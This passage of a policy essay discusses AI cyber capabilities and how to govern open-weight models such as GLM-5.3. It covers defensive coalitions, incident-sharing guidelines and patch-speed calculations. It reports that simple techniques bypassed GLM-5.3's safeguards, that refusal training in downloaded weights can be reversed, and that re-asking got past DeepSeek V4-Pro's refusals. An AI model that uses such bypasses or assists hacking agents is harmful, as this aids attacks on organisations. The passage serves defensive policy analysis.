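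By the Black Hat security conference that summer, the alliance had more than 120 member organisations. The Linux Foundation then asked for comments on draft guidelines called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face helped draft. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* says the guidelines are meant to help organisations learn from one another's incidents with AI agents. SAFE could be the alliance's most useful product, because a company that has just been attacked knows things that no laboratory test would reveal. Its value will depend on whether companies voluntarily report embarrassing incidents.

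### Who can govern a private copy?

Anthropic replied to the case for open weights on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe Glasswing as a head start and write that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They object that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious users can do, but accept that defenders can benefit too.

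Anthropic sells closed models and was testing a competitor's product, so independent results matter here. Tests by the security firm Irregular are consistent with Anthropic's. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of Irregular's offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times, and it completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate test, so GLM-5.3 is well short of the strongest closed models.

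Stronger safeguards at launch would only partly meet Anthropic's objection. Z.ai had added filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to refuse malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen quote critics who say such protections become harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model. The filters and monitoring on the developer's service do not cover downloaded copies. Those copies keep the refusal training, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI did not need to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, because it got past the model's occasional refusals by asking again.

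Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, considers privately run models a bigger danger than gated ones. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he describes criminals managing teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in. Criminals who run a private copy don't risk losing an account, so an unmonitored model from February may be more useful to them than a better one that investigators monitor.

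The Open Secure AI Alliance, Akrites and Glasswing have no means of governing a copy of a model that runs in isolation. NOOA can record what an honest company's agents do, but a criminal will not install it. The alliance could still make its members' own models harder to misuse and help victims understand attacks.

### Repairs, warnings and wider access

A coalition has much more control over how quickly its members repair software than over when an outsider publishes a model. The table applies the head-start calculation to faster repairs.

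| Head start | Still open at a half-life of 358 days | At 179 days | At 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| 210 days | 67% | 44% | 20% |

Halving the half-life has the same effect as doubling the head start. To get from 79% to 40% by delaying attackers instead, defenders would need a lead of about 16 months, and no recent estimate is close to that. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to find and deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Few organisations can do that for everything they run, but a coalition could help by testing and packaging updates in advance, so that users get them soon after the fix becomes public.

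A coalition could also use the open model to decide what to repair first. Anyone can run GLM-5.3, so the coalition can test which flaws an attacker with the same model could exploit. If other software costs about as much as Firefox did in Epoch's test, trying the model on 1,000 recent patches would cost around $1 million, less than OpenAI spent scanning the Linux kernel. The coalition should then prioritize updates for the patches that the model turned into working attacks.

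Developers outside a coalition can share warnings with its members even if they don't follow its rules. Z.ai spent its two-week delay evaluating GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners. Two weeks is too short for many repairs, since at a half-life of 358 days companies would close less than 3% of their open flaws in that time. But it is long enough to tell defenders which kinds of attack to expect and what signs to look for. Coalition members could offer to test an outsider's model in confidence before release, though political distrust between the United States and China would make that difficult.

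Wider access to a closed model matters most once an open model has caught up with it, because restricting the closed model then does little to hinder a skilled attacker. A coalition could agree in advance to relax access at that point but keep monitoring accounts, which still deters people who can't run a large model themselves. It could also approve emergency responders before they need help, and pay someone to host open models for hospitals and small firms that lack the hardware. Anthropic began accepting applications for access to Mythos from ordinary security teams on 6 October, a week after it wrote that comparable models had arrived.
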